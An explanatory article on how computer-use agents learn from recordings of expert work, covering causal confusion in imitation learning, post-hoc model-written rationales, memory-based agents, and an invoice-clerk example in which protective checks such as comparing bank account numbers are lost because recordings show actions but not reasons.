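# Recovering the reasons behind expert actions when agents learn from screen recordings

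## What an agent gets from a recording of expert work

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It receives an image of the screen, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and repeats this with each new screen until it completes the task or gives up. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song et al., 2025) divides this work into planning a sequence of steps, which requires knowledge of the domain, and grounding, which means turning each step into an action on the right button or field.

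One common way to teach such an agent is to record someone who already does the job well. A demonstration is a single performance of a task that the agent uses as an example, and the recording is evidence of that performance. The expert only has to work as usual. The recording also captures details that nobody would think to write down, like which of two similar menus holds the right command, but it seldom captures why the expert did any of it. The agent can do without the reasons while it repeats the same task under the same conditions. Once something differs, it needs them to work out which steps it can change or skip.

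### What a recording holds and what it lacks

A full recording combines video of the screen, a log of input events, and accessibility labels. The log records each mouse movement, click and keystroke with its time. The labels are the names and roles that an application gives its controls so that screen-reading software can announce them to blind users. With all three, an agent can identify a click at some pair of coordinates as a click on the button "Approve payment" at 10:42.

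Many recordings fall short of this. The recording tool from OpenCUA, an open project for building computer-use agents, pairs video with timestamped mouse and keyboard events. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) relied on that pairing to train their own system in *VideoAgentTrek*. Labels are less dependable, and Song and colleagues worked from the pixels alone because they found labels so often incomplete, inconsistent or missing.

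Software then cuts the recording into a trajectory, a sequence of screen states with the action that the person took in each. Song and colleagues write it as

τ = (O₀, a₀, O₁, a₁, …, O_T, a_T, O_{T+1})

where each O is a screen and each a is the action that led to the next one. The notation has no place for a goal or a reason. Lu and colleagues do add one. Each step in their format carries a short "inner monologue" next to the screenshot and the action, but the monologue doesn't come from the person in the video. As Lu and colleagues put it, the recovered actions "omit the stepwise rationale", so they have a language model write one afterwards.

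An ordinary screen recorder logs where the pointer is but not where the person is looking. If an expert spends four seconds reading a figure and finds it in order, the log contains only a four-second gap, the same as if the expert had stopped to drink coffee. The recording also misses anything off the screen, such as a phone call to a supplier, a question to a colleague, or a note stuck to the monitor.

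A recording also omits knowledge and reasoning that never led to an action. An expert may consider two ways to proceed and reject one, but the trajectory contains only the one taken. Rules the expert knows by heart are missing too, because someone who knows that a certain supplier tends to bill twice in December doesn't need to look it up. And when an expert checks something and finds it fine, the recording doesn't show what they would have done if it weren't. They might have stopped, phoned someone, or corrected the entry and gone on. For an agent that will eventually encounter a failed check, that missing response is probably the most useful part of the check.

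### Two uses of a recording

The first use is training. Developers adjust a model's parameters on many trajectories until it can use the state of the screen to predict the action the person took. When the training includes no account of the goal, the method is called behavioral cloning. It needs a lot of data, which is expensive to collect from people. Song and colleagues report that OpenCUA's dataset of about 22,000 hand-labeled tasks took six months and more than $32,000.

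Training of this kind makes agents more capable. Song and colleagues trained two small open models on their trajectories and tested them on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The success rate of Qwen 2.5-VL, a general model, rose from 1.9% to 13.0%, and that of UI-TARS-1.5, which was already specialized for computer use, rose from 27.3% to 31.1%. These 2025 models are far behind those of late 2026, so the absolute scores matter little now. The more durable result is that wrong labels for what the person did can leave an agent worse than it was without the extra training. When the team trained UI-TARS-1.5 on the same videos with labels from a less accurate method, its score fell to 23.8%. The benchmark measures whether the agent finished the task, not whether it would have kept an expert's precautions.

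The second use of a recording is to draft a skill file, which leaves the model unchanged. A skill file is a set of written instructions that an agent reads when it does the task. It can be drafted by hand or from a demonstration, and a single demonstration can be enough. Skill files are practical because a person can open one, see that a step is wrong or a reason is missing, and fix it, which nobody can do with a habit stored in a model's parameters.

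Developers can also skip the drafting and put a trajectory directly into the model's prompt as a worked example. Song and colleagues tried this with three general models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Screenshots alone from a relevant tutorial didn't help o3 or Claude and slightly lowered Gemini's score. Adding the actions between the screenshots raised all three models above their unaided scores, by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. OSWorld has 369 tasks, so the gain is roughly two to four tasks per model, which is too small to rely on heavily. Still, all three models followed the same pattern, in which the screenshots were of little use unless the prompt also described what the person had done.

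### Getting actions out of plain video

Most video of people using computers has no input log. A spreadsheet tutorial on YouTube shows the pointer moving and the cells filling up, but not the clicks. A technique from robotics called inverse dynamics can infer the missing actions. A model receives two consecutive screens and predicts the action that turned the first into the second. If a menu is closed in one frame and open in the next, someone most likely clicked on it.

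To train their version, Song and colleagues had software act on live web pages and stored about 600,000 transitions, each with a screen, an action and the screen that followed. Their model learned to predict which of six basic actions was taken (click, release, scroll, type, wait or move), along with the position or typed text where needed. On held-out examples it predicted the right type of action 95.8% of the time, and both the type and the details 91.7% of the time. Accuracy was lowest for typing, at 86%. The model produced 53,125 trajectories across 69 applications from YouTube tutorials. Lu and colleagues used two models, one to find when an action starts and stops in the video and another to work out what was clicked or typed. They obtained 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos, about 39 per video.

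Those accuracies are high for a single step, but errors accumulate over a whole task. If each step were 91.7% likely to be correct and errors were independent, a ten-step trajectory would be entirely correct only about 42% of the time. The test examples came from automated browsing of web pages, so accuracy on a person's desktop work could well be different.

The software that generated those 600,000 transitions sampled its actions, favoring common ones like clicks. The model learned to label actions accurately even though no expert had chosen any of them for a purpose. Recovering what someone did is evidently a separate problem from recovering why, so progress on the first won't necessarily help with the second.

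Cleaning the videos can even remove reasons that the recordings contained. Lu and colleagues kept only stretches of at least six seconds in which a cursor was visible in at least 80% of the frames, which cut about 10,000 hours of video to 7,377. They wanted to remove, among other things, passages where the presenter stops to explain something from slides. Song and colleagues likewise dropped segments that show a person talking to the camera. Both choices make sense if the aim is to collect clicks, but presenters are fairly likely to give reasons when they stop clicking to explain something. Lu and colleagues recover some of this explanation by giving the model that writes their monologues a transcript of what the presenter said within a minute of each action.

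### Recording at work

Recording people to instruct agents is now a product feature as well as a research method. OpenAI introduced Record & Replay in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in July with Record a skill. In both, the user chooses which task to record.

Meta tried a much broader recording effort with its own staff. In April 2026, Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) made the plan public, drawing on internal memos that described new tracking software for the computers of employees in the United States. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the software would also take some screenshots and would run on a designated list of work applications and websites. According to the memo, staff could contribute simply by doing their daily work. A spokesperson told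 Roytburg that "our models need real examples of how people actually use them", meaning computers, and mentioned mouse movements, button clicks and dropdown menus. Recordings without reasons are quite well suited to teaching this kind of grounding, but the wider aim of agents that carry out work tasks on their own requires more than such recordings provide.

Employees could not at first opt out of the programme, which Meta called the Model Capability Initiative, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried about passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that they were helping to build their own replacements. In June, Meta let staff pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions, according to a company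 memo quoted in RTÉ's *Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. Meta later suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. In September, Business Standard reported that the programme was still suspended and that Meta had not said whether it ever trained a model on the data. The company has said that participation would be optional if the programme resumed.

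The pause button can also remove important work from the data. People pause when something sensitive is on the screen, and careful work often happens on those screens. If an accountant stops the recorder whenever bank details appear, the recording will leave out the bank checks, and nothing in it will show that they were part of the job.

### The invoice clerk

Suppose a clerk pays a company's supplier invoices. Each morning the clerk exports the list of suppliers to a spreadsheet and sorts it. For each invoice, the clerk opens the last paid invoice from the same supplier and compares the two bank account numbers. The clerk leaves invoices above 10,000 until the afternoon and pays the others straight away.

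One invoice in 200 carries a fraudulent account number, put there by someone who wants the payment for themselves. Paying it loses 1,000 units, and comparing the accounts costs 1 unit of effort. (The units put money and effort on one scale, and to keep the sums simple the loss is the same for every fraudulent invoice, whatever its amount.) Without the comparison, the expected loss per invoice is

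1/200 × 1,000 = 5 units.

If the comparison catches every fraud, the clerk spends 1 unit of effort per invoice to prevent an average loss of 5 units, a net saving of 4. Over 200 invoices, the clerk spends 200 units to prevent a loss of 1,000.

The comparison is a protective check, a step that guards against a rare harm and usually changes nothing visible. The numbers match on 199 out of 200 invoices, and the clerk pays those as they would have without the comparison. A recording of 20 invoices has about a 90% chance (0.995²⁰) of containing no fraud, so in most recordings of that length the check appears to serve no purpose.

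Sorting the supplier list is an incidental habit, a step the expert repeats even though it serves neither the goal nor safety. Suppose the clerk picked it up years ago, when the payment program had no search box. The current program has one, and nothing later in the task depends on the sorted list. An agent that copies the habit wastes a little time and leaves an unneeded file of supplier data on the disk, which is a minor problem.

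The habit is much easier to see on the recording than the check. Each time, the clerk opens a new program, creates a file and clicks several times. For the check, the clerk only opens an old invoice and closes it again. The important part is the clerk looking from one number to the other, which doesn't change the screen. Song and colleagues' model can recognize six actions, and the nearest match for this one is "wait".

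An agent could tell the two steps apart if it knew the rationale for each, meaning the consideration that made the expert take the step, including the condition under which the expert would skip it. "The clerk compares the account numbers to verify them" is a description rather than a rationale, because it doesn't indicate when the clerk could skip the comparison. A rationale would be that someone may have swapped the account number on the invoice, and paying the wrong account costs far more than checking. Under that rationale, the clerk could stop comparing if the payment program took account numbers from a locked supplier record and ignored the one on the invoice. The clerk could also stop if fraud became rare enough. If a wrong payment loses 1,000 units and a check costs 1, the check is worth making only while fraud affects more than one invoice in 1,000. The sorting began because the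 old program couldn't search, so its rationale lapsed when the new program arrived.

The clerk leaves the large invoices until the afternoon, and the recording doesn't show why. Perhaps a manager who has to approve large payments only comes in at noon. Perhaps customers' payments arrive by midday, and the company's account could run short before then. Or the clerk may just prefer to deal with big sums after lunch. The delay would be a protective check in the first two cases and an incidental habit in the third. The three reasons also call for different behavior on an unusual day. If the manager is on leave, the agent has to wait for another approver under the first reason, can pay once there is enough money in the account under the second, and could have paid at nine under the third. But if the manager comes in and the money arrives at noon every day, a hundred days of recordings will fit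 all three reasons equally well.

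## Why copying actions does not recover reasons

In behavioral cloning, developers adjust a model π to make the following average as small as possible over pairs of an observation o, usually a screenshot, and the expert's action a:

L(π) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ)

N is the number of pairs, and ℓ is the penalty for a poor prediction. When the model chooses among separate actions, such as which button to click, the usual penalty is −log π(aᵢ | oᵢ). It is close to zero when the model gives the expert's action a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls.

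The formula has no term for why the expert acted. Anything in the observation that helps predict the action lowers the penalty, whether it caused the action, resulted from it or just happened to be on the screen. Training can even favor an incidental feature over the true cause if that feature is easier to detect.

### The brake light

Suppose a 1,000-frame video from inside a car shows the driver stopping for pedestrians five times and braking for 20 frames each time. A dashboard light comes on one frame after the driver presses the brake pedal and goes off one frame after the driver releases it. A model that brakes whenever the light is on will be wrong in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after braking ends, for a total of ten errors and 99% accuracy. A model that looks for pedestrians has a harder task and could easily make more errors. But when the first model drives the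 car, the light comes on only after the model brakes, so the model never brakes.

The brake light example, though not its numbers, comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Causal confusion is an imitator's reliance on something that merely accompanies the expert's action instead of what caused it. In the paper's illustration, two identical models learn from the same drives, but one has the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the masked one drives well. The light is a good guide as long as a human who brakes for pedestrians is driving. Once the model drives, its own actions determine what it sees next, and the light no longer reliably corresponds to the presence of pedestrians.

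De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained two imitators with the same network design and demonstrations. One could also see the previous action, as an extra number in the control tasks or a small symbol on the screen in the Atari games. The other got random noise in place of the number, or the unaltered screen. Both predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on examples held back from training. When they had to act, the imitator with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other or never caught up. In Pong, it played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

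The same thing happened in a more realistic setting. Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019) trained models to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, some with a history of the car's past positions and some without. As de Haan and colleagues point out, the models with the history were better at predicting the driving in recordings kept out of training, but they drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Developers often test imitators on such recordings. That test can miss causal confusion completely, and the confused model may even score higher.

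### Finding the cause by intervention

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose treating each feature of the observation as either a cause of the expert's action or irrelevant to it. With n features there are 2ⁿ hypotheses about which ones are causes, which is over a billion for the 30 features they extracted from each Pong frame. They train a single network while hiding random sets of features, so that it can imitate the expert under any of these hypotheses. They then search for the right hypothesis by intervention, which means changing something and seeing what happens. One method is to run the network under different hypotheses and give more weight to those that earn more reward. The other is to find the situations where the hypotheses disagree most and ask the expert what to do there.

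Letting the network act identified the correct features in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of attempts, and in Pong and UpNDown it made up for the harm done by the added symbol. Asking the expert also helped in MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels situations that the imitator gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of answers for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper to do about as well. Asking the expert did not help in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well the imitator plays.

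Either approach would be hard to use on the invoice clerk's work. An agent that learned by acting would have to pay some invoices without comparing the account numbers and find out from the losses that the comparison matters. A game returns a score after every attempt, but only one invoice in 200 is fraudulent, so the agent would probably learn nothing from tens of attempts, and each fraud that got through would cost 1,000 units. Asking the clerk would cost less, for example by showing them an invoice with the wrong account number, but someone would first have to suspect that the account number was important.

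Later researchers looked for easier methods. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the "copycat problem", in which the misleading feature is the expert's previous action. Because that feature is known in advance, the fix is simpler and needs only the existing demonstrations. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the system's starting state and use the results to decide which features to hide from the imitator. Their method needs neither expert queries nor rewards, and they demonstrated it on two small control problems. To apply it to office work, researchers might plant a wrong account number before the clerk starts.

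### The same failure in newer systems

Larger networks have not solved the problem. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes, which the robot did not need, lay on the table during training. When the team removed them, performance dropped drastically. De Haan and colleagues' method, adapted to a modern robot policy, recovered much of the loss. *What Matters, When?* (2026) still lists sensitivity to irrelevant visual details as an unsolved problem, including for robot models pretrained at large scale on images and language.

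Training a model with rewards instead of imitation may not avoid this problem. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used rewards for correct answers to train a language model that could search the web or run Python code. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and half were mathematical. Before each factual question, they put a line of metadata that looked like an entry from a web index. They then added the same line to school-level math problems, where searching does not help. The trained model searched on 40.1% of these problems, compared with 0.9% without the line. Before training, it had almost never searched on them, with or without the line, so what it already knew about arithmetic did not stop it from learning to search when the line appeared.

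The needless searches barely affected accuracy, which was 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without it. A benchmark that scores only answers would therefore have missed nearly all of the problem. The model picked up a false cue only for the tool it had learned to use well, so greater capability doesn't necessarily make an agent less confused.

Yang and colleagues removed the effect by penalizing tool calls that a second language model judged unnecessary. This relied on the judge model's existing knowledge of what a web search is for. They define a call as necessary if a competent model cannot answer the question correctly without it. By that standard, the clerk's comparison of account numbers is unnecessary on 199 of 200 invoices. Penalties from a judge that looked at invoices one at a time could therefore train the agent to drop the check.

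There is less evidence on computer-use agents themselves. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents on interfaces designed to manipulate users, such as by hiding subscriptions. The agents often finished the task without noticing the manipulation. The paper attributes this partly to training in which agents "inherit actions without reasons from human trajectories", because logs rarely include signs of caution such as pausing over odd wording or scrolling down to the fine print. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by varying how the agents were trained. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a position paper, likewise argues that agents trained on demonstrations replay fixed sequences and cannot recover when the interface changes.

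### When the cause is missing from the recording

In the brake-light example, the pedestrian is visible in the picture, so the model could have learned to use that cue. The problem is harder when the expert acts on something the imitator never observes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) connects the two cases by treating the road hazard as a hidden common cause, or unobserved confounder, that makes the driver brake and turns on the light. If the camera doesn't capture the hazard, hiding the dashboard will stop the model from relying on the light, but the model will still lack the information it needs to decide when to brake.

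Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, built simulated tasks with hidden causes. In one, an ant-like robot walks through a maze. The expert knows which way the robot's body is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. The wind also affects how the robot moves. During training, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns, so ordinary imitators learn to follow it, and they walk into walls when the wind changes. Across the tasks, methods that ignored hidden causes succeeded close to 0% of the time, while the team's methods averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate.

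Tagor and colleagues had to supply a causal diagram to get that result. The diagram shows which variables influence which others, including where hidden influences enter, and the imitator uses it to determine that it should ignore the compass. Nobody has such a diagram for the clerk's job. Anyone who could draw one, with an arrow to the payment from the account number but not from the sorted list, would already know a large part of the rationale.

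Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, ask how much an imitator can correct without such a diagram or access to the expert. They separate hidden causes that the expert can see from those that nobody sees. Their example is an airline whose staff set profit margins on tickets. The staff know about seasonal demand and upcoming events, but the dataset leaves both out. Operating costs also push the final price up and down, and the staff don't know these costs when they set the margin. The recorded action is then

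aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜᵒ) + uₜᵋ

where π_E is the expert's policy, sₜ is the recorded state, uₜᵒ is what only the expert sees, and uₜᵋ is the noise from costs. An imitator that simply predicts prices from the record will learn the noise as if it were part of the expert's judgment, because past costs have left their mark on the prices in that record.

The correction relies on the noise fading with time. If costs today are unrelated to costs k steps ago, then history from before that point can't contain today's noise. Shao and colleagues therefore look for a policy π_h that satisfies

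E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

where hₜ is the full history and hₜ₋ₖ is the part that ends k steps earlier. In words, across all occasions with the same older history, the imitator's predictions must match the recorded actions on average. Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument. In a simulated version of the airline, ordinary cloning earned little more than random pricing did, and the corrected method came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as k grew, since older history contains less information about the present.

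The method can remove noise that the expert never reacted to. It can also recover some of what the expert knew, as long as that knowledge left traces in earlier steps, as a busy season does in the prices of the previous weeks. It can't identify the hidden information itself. The remaining problem appears in the upper limit that Shao and colleagues prove for how far the imitator falls short of the expert over T steps:

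T²(cεν + 2δ)

Here ε is the training error, c and ν depend on the noise and on how informative the older history is, and δ measures how much of the expert's private information cannot be inferred from the past. More data can shrink ε but not δ. If a supplier phones the clerk to say that its bank account has changed, the imitator cannot predict the call from earlier screens, so it can only act on an average of what the clerk does with and without such a call.

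The method also relies on assumptions that recorded office work may not meet. The noise must add to the action, which is natural for a price but less so for a choice between buttons. Developers must also know k or an upper limit for it, and in general they can't verify this from the data. Shao and colleagues warn that the approach does not suit every field, and name healthcare in particular.

### Adding the expert's gaze

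A person's eyes offer a clue about which parts of the screen mattered. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, placed an eye tracker under the monitor while people played 15 Atari games, for 1,160 minutes in total, and drove in a simulator for another 71. For each frame they turned the gaze points into a soft-edged map of where the person was looking, including nearby moments before and after. They then trained the imitator with two penalties:

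L(π) = L_BC(π) + λ L_GP(π)

The training loss adds a second penalty, weighted by λ, to the ordinary cloning penalty. This second penalty grows when the parts of the image that most activate the network differ from the parts the person looked at. Once trained, the imitator works without an eye tracker.

In games with the previous action printed on the screen, GABRIL scored on average 27.1% higher than plain cloning, while the next-best penalty-based method gained 12.8%. Without the printed action, the gains were 13.0% and 5.2%. Results varied widely by game, and in two of the 15, gaze made practically no difference when the action was printed. In Qbert, the printed action cut plain cloning's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze recovered only part of the loss, raising the score to 5,840. In the driving simulator, the improvement was a little over 8% on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. Banayeeanzade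 and colleagues say their method is not designed for the copycat problem, where the misleading information lies in the sequence of past actions.

Ordinary screen recordings contain no gaze data, so this would require new equipment and new recordings. For the invoices it might be worth the trouble, because it would reveal the clerk's comparison of the account numbers. But the clerk also looks at the supplier list while sorting it. Gaze can show what an expert was attending to, but it doesn't show what the expert would have done if the numbers had differed. (CIVIL, another method from robotics, has the expert point out the relevant features directly.)

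### Agents that only read past trajectories

Many agents now keep a memory of earlier runs and retrieve the most similar ones when they start a new task. The model's parameters stay the same, so the cloning penalty plays no part. False patterns still get through. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tested this with a benchmark of 21,972 false patterns drawn from four existing datasets, which cover household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. The patterns are of three types:

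- **A recorded common cause.** In the household tasks, agents that go to the fridge first tend to succeed. This is because many of them have been told to cool something. Visiting the fridge and succeeding had a correlation of 0.62, which fell to 0.03 once the researchers took the type of task into account.
- **An unrecorded common cause.** Agents that explore in a spiral also tend to succeed, because well-tuned agents do both. The memory contains no information about how well tuned an agent was.
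- **Selective storage.** Suppose a memory keeps only invoices from new suppliers and payments that failed. Every stored invoice from an old supplier will then be a failed payment, and old suppliers will seem to cause failures.

The researchers placed such patterns in the memory and counted how often agents reasoned from them. The table gives results as percentages for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, with no memory and with a memory system called A-Mem.

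| | Household tasks, no memory | Household tasks, A-Mem | Shopping, no memory | Shopping, A-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original tasks | 51.9 | 76.3 | 29.7 | 44.3 |
| Misled by a recorded common cause | 10.6 | 39.5 | 14.3 | 51.4 |
| Misled by an unrecorded common cause | 7.3 | 61.8 | 8.9 | 38.7 |
| Misled by selective storage | 15.8 | 33.2 | 11.7 | 62.5 |

Memory made the agent better at its job but also much easier to mislead. Part of that vulnerability comes from the test's design, since an agent without memory never sees the planted patterns. The figures therefore show the effect of a false pattern once it is in memory, but provide little evidence of how often false patterns get there without being planted.

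Unrecorded causes usually misled agents more often than the other two sources of error. With another model, Llama 4, this was true on every one of the four datasets except long conversations, whichever memory system the agents used. The results for Qwen were more mixed, as the shopping columns show. *The Trap of Trajectory* attributes the general pattern to how retrieval works. A memory system looks for entries that resemble the current task and doesn't check whether anything in them caused the outcome. Entries can be filtered by cause only if the cause was recorded. The paper's correction, CAMEL, adjusts how memory stores and ranks entries. It reduced all three kinds of error, but in the household tasks, unrecorded causes still misled agents using Llama 4 and a memory system called G-Memory 38.3% of the time, down from 57.6%.

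Once a mistake is in memory, it can spread. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to follow the past runs they retrieve, so a faulty run leads to another, which is also stored. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a longer loop for agents that also write down general rules. A wrong rule shapes the agent's next runs, and when the agent later draws lessons from those runs, it may derive the same rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't necessarily help, because the runs it influenced are still there. Wang and colleagues found statistical links between earlier and later rules that fit this account but don't prove it.

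Wang and colleagues instead store only the runs, write fresh guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. On the science tasks with the model Llama-4-Scout, this method had a success rate of 30.6%, compared with 20.0% for an agent that stored only runs and 18.9% for one that stored only rules. An agent that stored both had a rate of 7.2%, slightly below the 9.4% of a basic agent without memory. With a stronger model, Gemma-4-31B, storing both did about as well as the new method, so permanent rules are not always harmful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that old mistakes can still return through the stored runs.

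### One clerk and sixty invoices

In most of these experiments, the imitator's mistake eventually showed up as a lower score. The clerk's recordings may contain nothing that would expose it. Even with 60 invoices, three times as many as in the earlier example, the chance that none is fraudulent is

0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 0.74.

So in about three out of four such recordings, the clerk pays every invoice. In those recordings, the comparison looks just like the sorting, because the clerk reliably does both before paying and neither ever changes an outcome.

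A cloned agent would probably copy both, but the only visible part of the check is opening an old invoice and closing it again. Since payment followed every time, the model with the lowest penalty always pays after closing the old invoice, whatever the numbers are. The closed invoice plays the same role as the brake light. If these steps take the agent 1 unit of effort, as the real check takes the clerk, the agent spends 1 unit per invoice and still loses an average of 5 to fraud. The total of 6 is worse than the 5 it would lose by skipping the check, and far worse than the 1 unit that a real check takes. Held-out recordings without fraud would not reveal the problem, because the agent's actions would match the clerk's.

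Longer recordings help only slowly. A recording needs about 600 invoices to have a 95% chance of including at least one fraud. Even then, the agent may see the clerk refuse to pay only once. That invoice has a supplier, an amount, a date and a mismatched account number, any of which would predict the refusal equally well. Watching several clerks might help, because they are more likely to share the check than the sorting habit. Inferring the clerk's goal from the same recordings is similarly difficult, since many goals would produce the same actions.

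### Children and useless steps

People also learn from demonstrations whose reasons they can't see. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching*, showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. When the box was transparent, so that they could see some of the steps did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly skipped those steps, while the children kept copying them. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, found that children did this even under time pressure and after a direct warning to avoid unnecessary steps, and concluded that children automatically see an adult's deliberate actions as causally necessary.

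Kenward (2012), in *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative*, disputes that conclusion. In the experiment, most of the children protested when a puppet left out the useless step, even when the puppet had already succeeded without it. They seem to have considered the step part of the proper way to do the task, which doesn't require believing that it works.

Children don't copy everything, though. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead. When the adult's hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own heads. When she was holding a blanket around herself, 21% did, apparently because the blanket explained why she hadn't used her hands. Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues (2011), in *Imitation in infancy*, offer a simpler explanation. Infants of that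 age need to lean on their hands to reach a lamp with their heads, and the adult whose hands were free had rested them on the table. The infants may have copied the movement they could perform, without working out the adult's reasons.

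## Reasons written by a model after the fact

The cheapest way to add reasons to a recording that has none is to have a language model write them. Developers give the model the screen before a step and the action the person took, and it writes a thought that might have led to that action. Nobody has to interrupt the expert, and the method works even on old recordings whose makers have left the company. Developers then train an agent to produce the thought and the action together. Lu and colleagues used this method to add inner monologues to YouTube tutorials.

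### OpenCUA's pipeline

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in detail in *OPENCUA*. Their dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks with an average of 18.6 steps each, recorded by students, crowd workers and staff of annotation companies. By GPT-4o's estimate, only 12.9% of the tasks involved professional knowledge. The people recording also wrote down each task's overall goal, which is the only part of the reasons for their actions that comes from a human.

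The pipeline starts with action reduction. A single task can produce thousands of low-level events, so software merges key presses into typed text, combines small scrolls into one, and keeps only the start and end points of each mouse movement. If a clerk runs the pointer along the digits of an account number while reading them, this step discards the path. The software then matches each action with an image of the screen just before it. For clicks, it uses a frame from before the pointer began to move, because an image taken right before the click would show the pointer already on the button and reveal where the click will land.

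Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, then plays three roles. As the reflector, it compares the screens before and after each action and checks whether the action and its written thought fit what is visible. If the step seems correct, the reflector describes what changed. If the step seems incorrect or redundant, the reflector explains the problem, and the step is ignored in training. As the generator, the model writes the thought from the goal, the earlier actions and reflections, the screenshots, and the code of the action it has to explain. For mouse actions, the coming click, which the agent is not shown, is marked in red for the generator, which also gets an enlarged image of the area around it.

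The generator's text has three levels: an observation of what is on the screen, a thought that reviews progress and plans ahead, and a one-line description of the action. Finally, as the summarizer, the model rewrites vague goals more precisely and scores each trajectory for efficiency, difficulty and fit with the goal. All this costs about $0.60 per task, or $0.03 per step. Recording the task cost roughly $0.90.

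### What the added text gained

Wang and colleagues trained a model on about 27,000 trajectories containing only screens and actions, and it completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld. A model trained on about as many trajectories with the full recipe, which added reasoning, completed 18.5%. The full recipe also included several recent screenshots at each step and some general training text, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gap. The team's ablations are more informative because they change one ingredient at a time.

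| Comparison | Variant | OSWorld success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thought in training | Short | 11.5 |
| | Long, with reflection | 15.3 |
| Levels of text in training | Thought and action only | 13.1 |
| | Mixture of all three formats | 18.5 |
| What the trained agent writes before acting | Action only | 16.9 |
| | Thought and action | 18.5 |
| | Observation, thought and action | 17.6 |

The first comparison used a smaller set of 17,000 trajectories, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. In it, better thoughts raised the agent's score by 3.8 percentage points, or about 14 of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent became better at correcting its own mistakes.

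In the last comparison, the same trained agent did nearly as well when it acted without first writing a thought. Much of the benefit apparently comes from training on the thoughts, and less from writing one before each step. Adding the observation lowered the score again. Wang and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that the descriptions often included irrelevant details of the screen, which may have misled the agent.

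The largest OpenCUA model reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the benchmark. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best agent of any kind 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The harder OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% on somewhat modified versions of these tasks, but the model fully completed only 41.7% of them. OpenCUA's figures are therefore evidence of how reasoning text affects fairly weak models, but not of how much the same text would help a strong one.

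### The redundancy filter

The reflector could discard the steps that protect against rare harm. This is an inference from the design, not a result Wang and colleagues report. After the invoice clerk opens and closes the old invoice, the screen looks the same as before, and nothing has been copied or filled in. A reflector that compares screens and is given only the goal of paying the invoice could reasonably label both steps redundant.

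The damage might extend beyond the two lost steps. The generator reads earlier reflections when it writes the next thought, so that the agent learns to notice mistakes and recover from them. If the reflector has mislabeled a check as a mistake, the next thought may describe the check as a detour, and the agent would learn that opening the old invoice is an error.

Other pipelines also favor short trajectories. *Evolving in Tasks* (2025) has agents attempt each task several times, uses code to verify which attempts succeeded, and prioritizes the successful attempts with the fewest steps. Another model then removes redundant or incorrect steps. For example, an agent might pay an invoice in eight steps if it compares the account numbers, or in six if it skips the comparison. Both approaches succeed on 199 of 200 invoices, so the method prioritizes the shorter one. On the one fraudulent invoice,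 an agent that compares the account numbers would withhold payment, and code that only verifies that a payment went out would count this as a failure while accepting the attempt that skipped the check.

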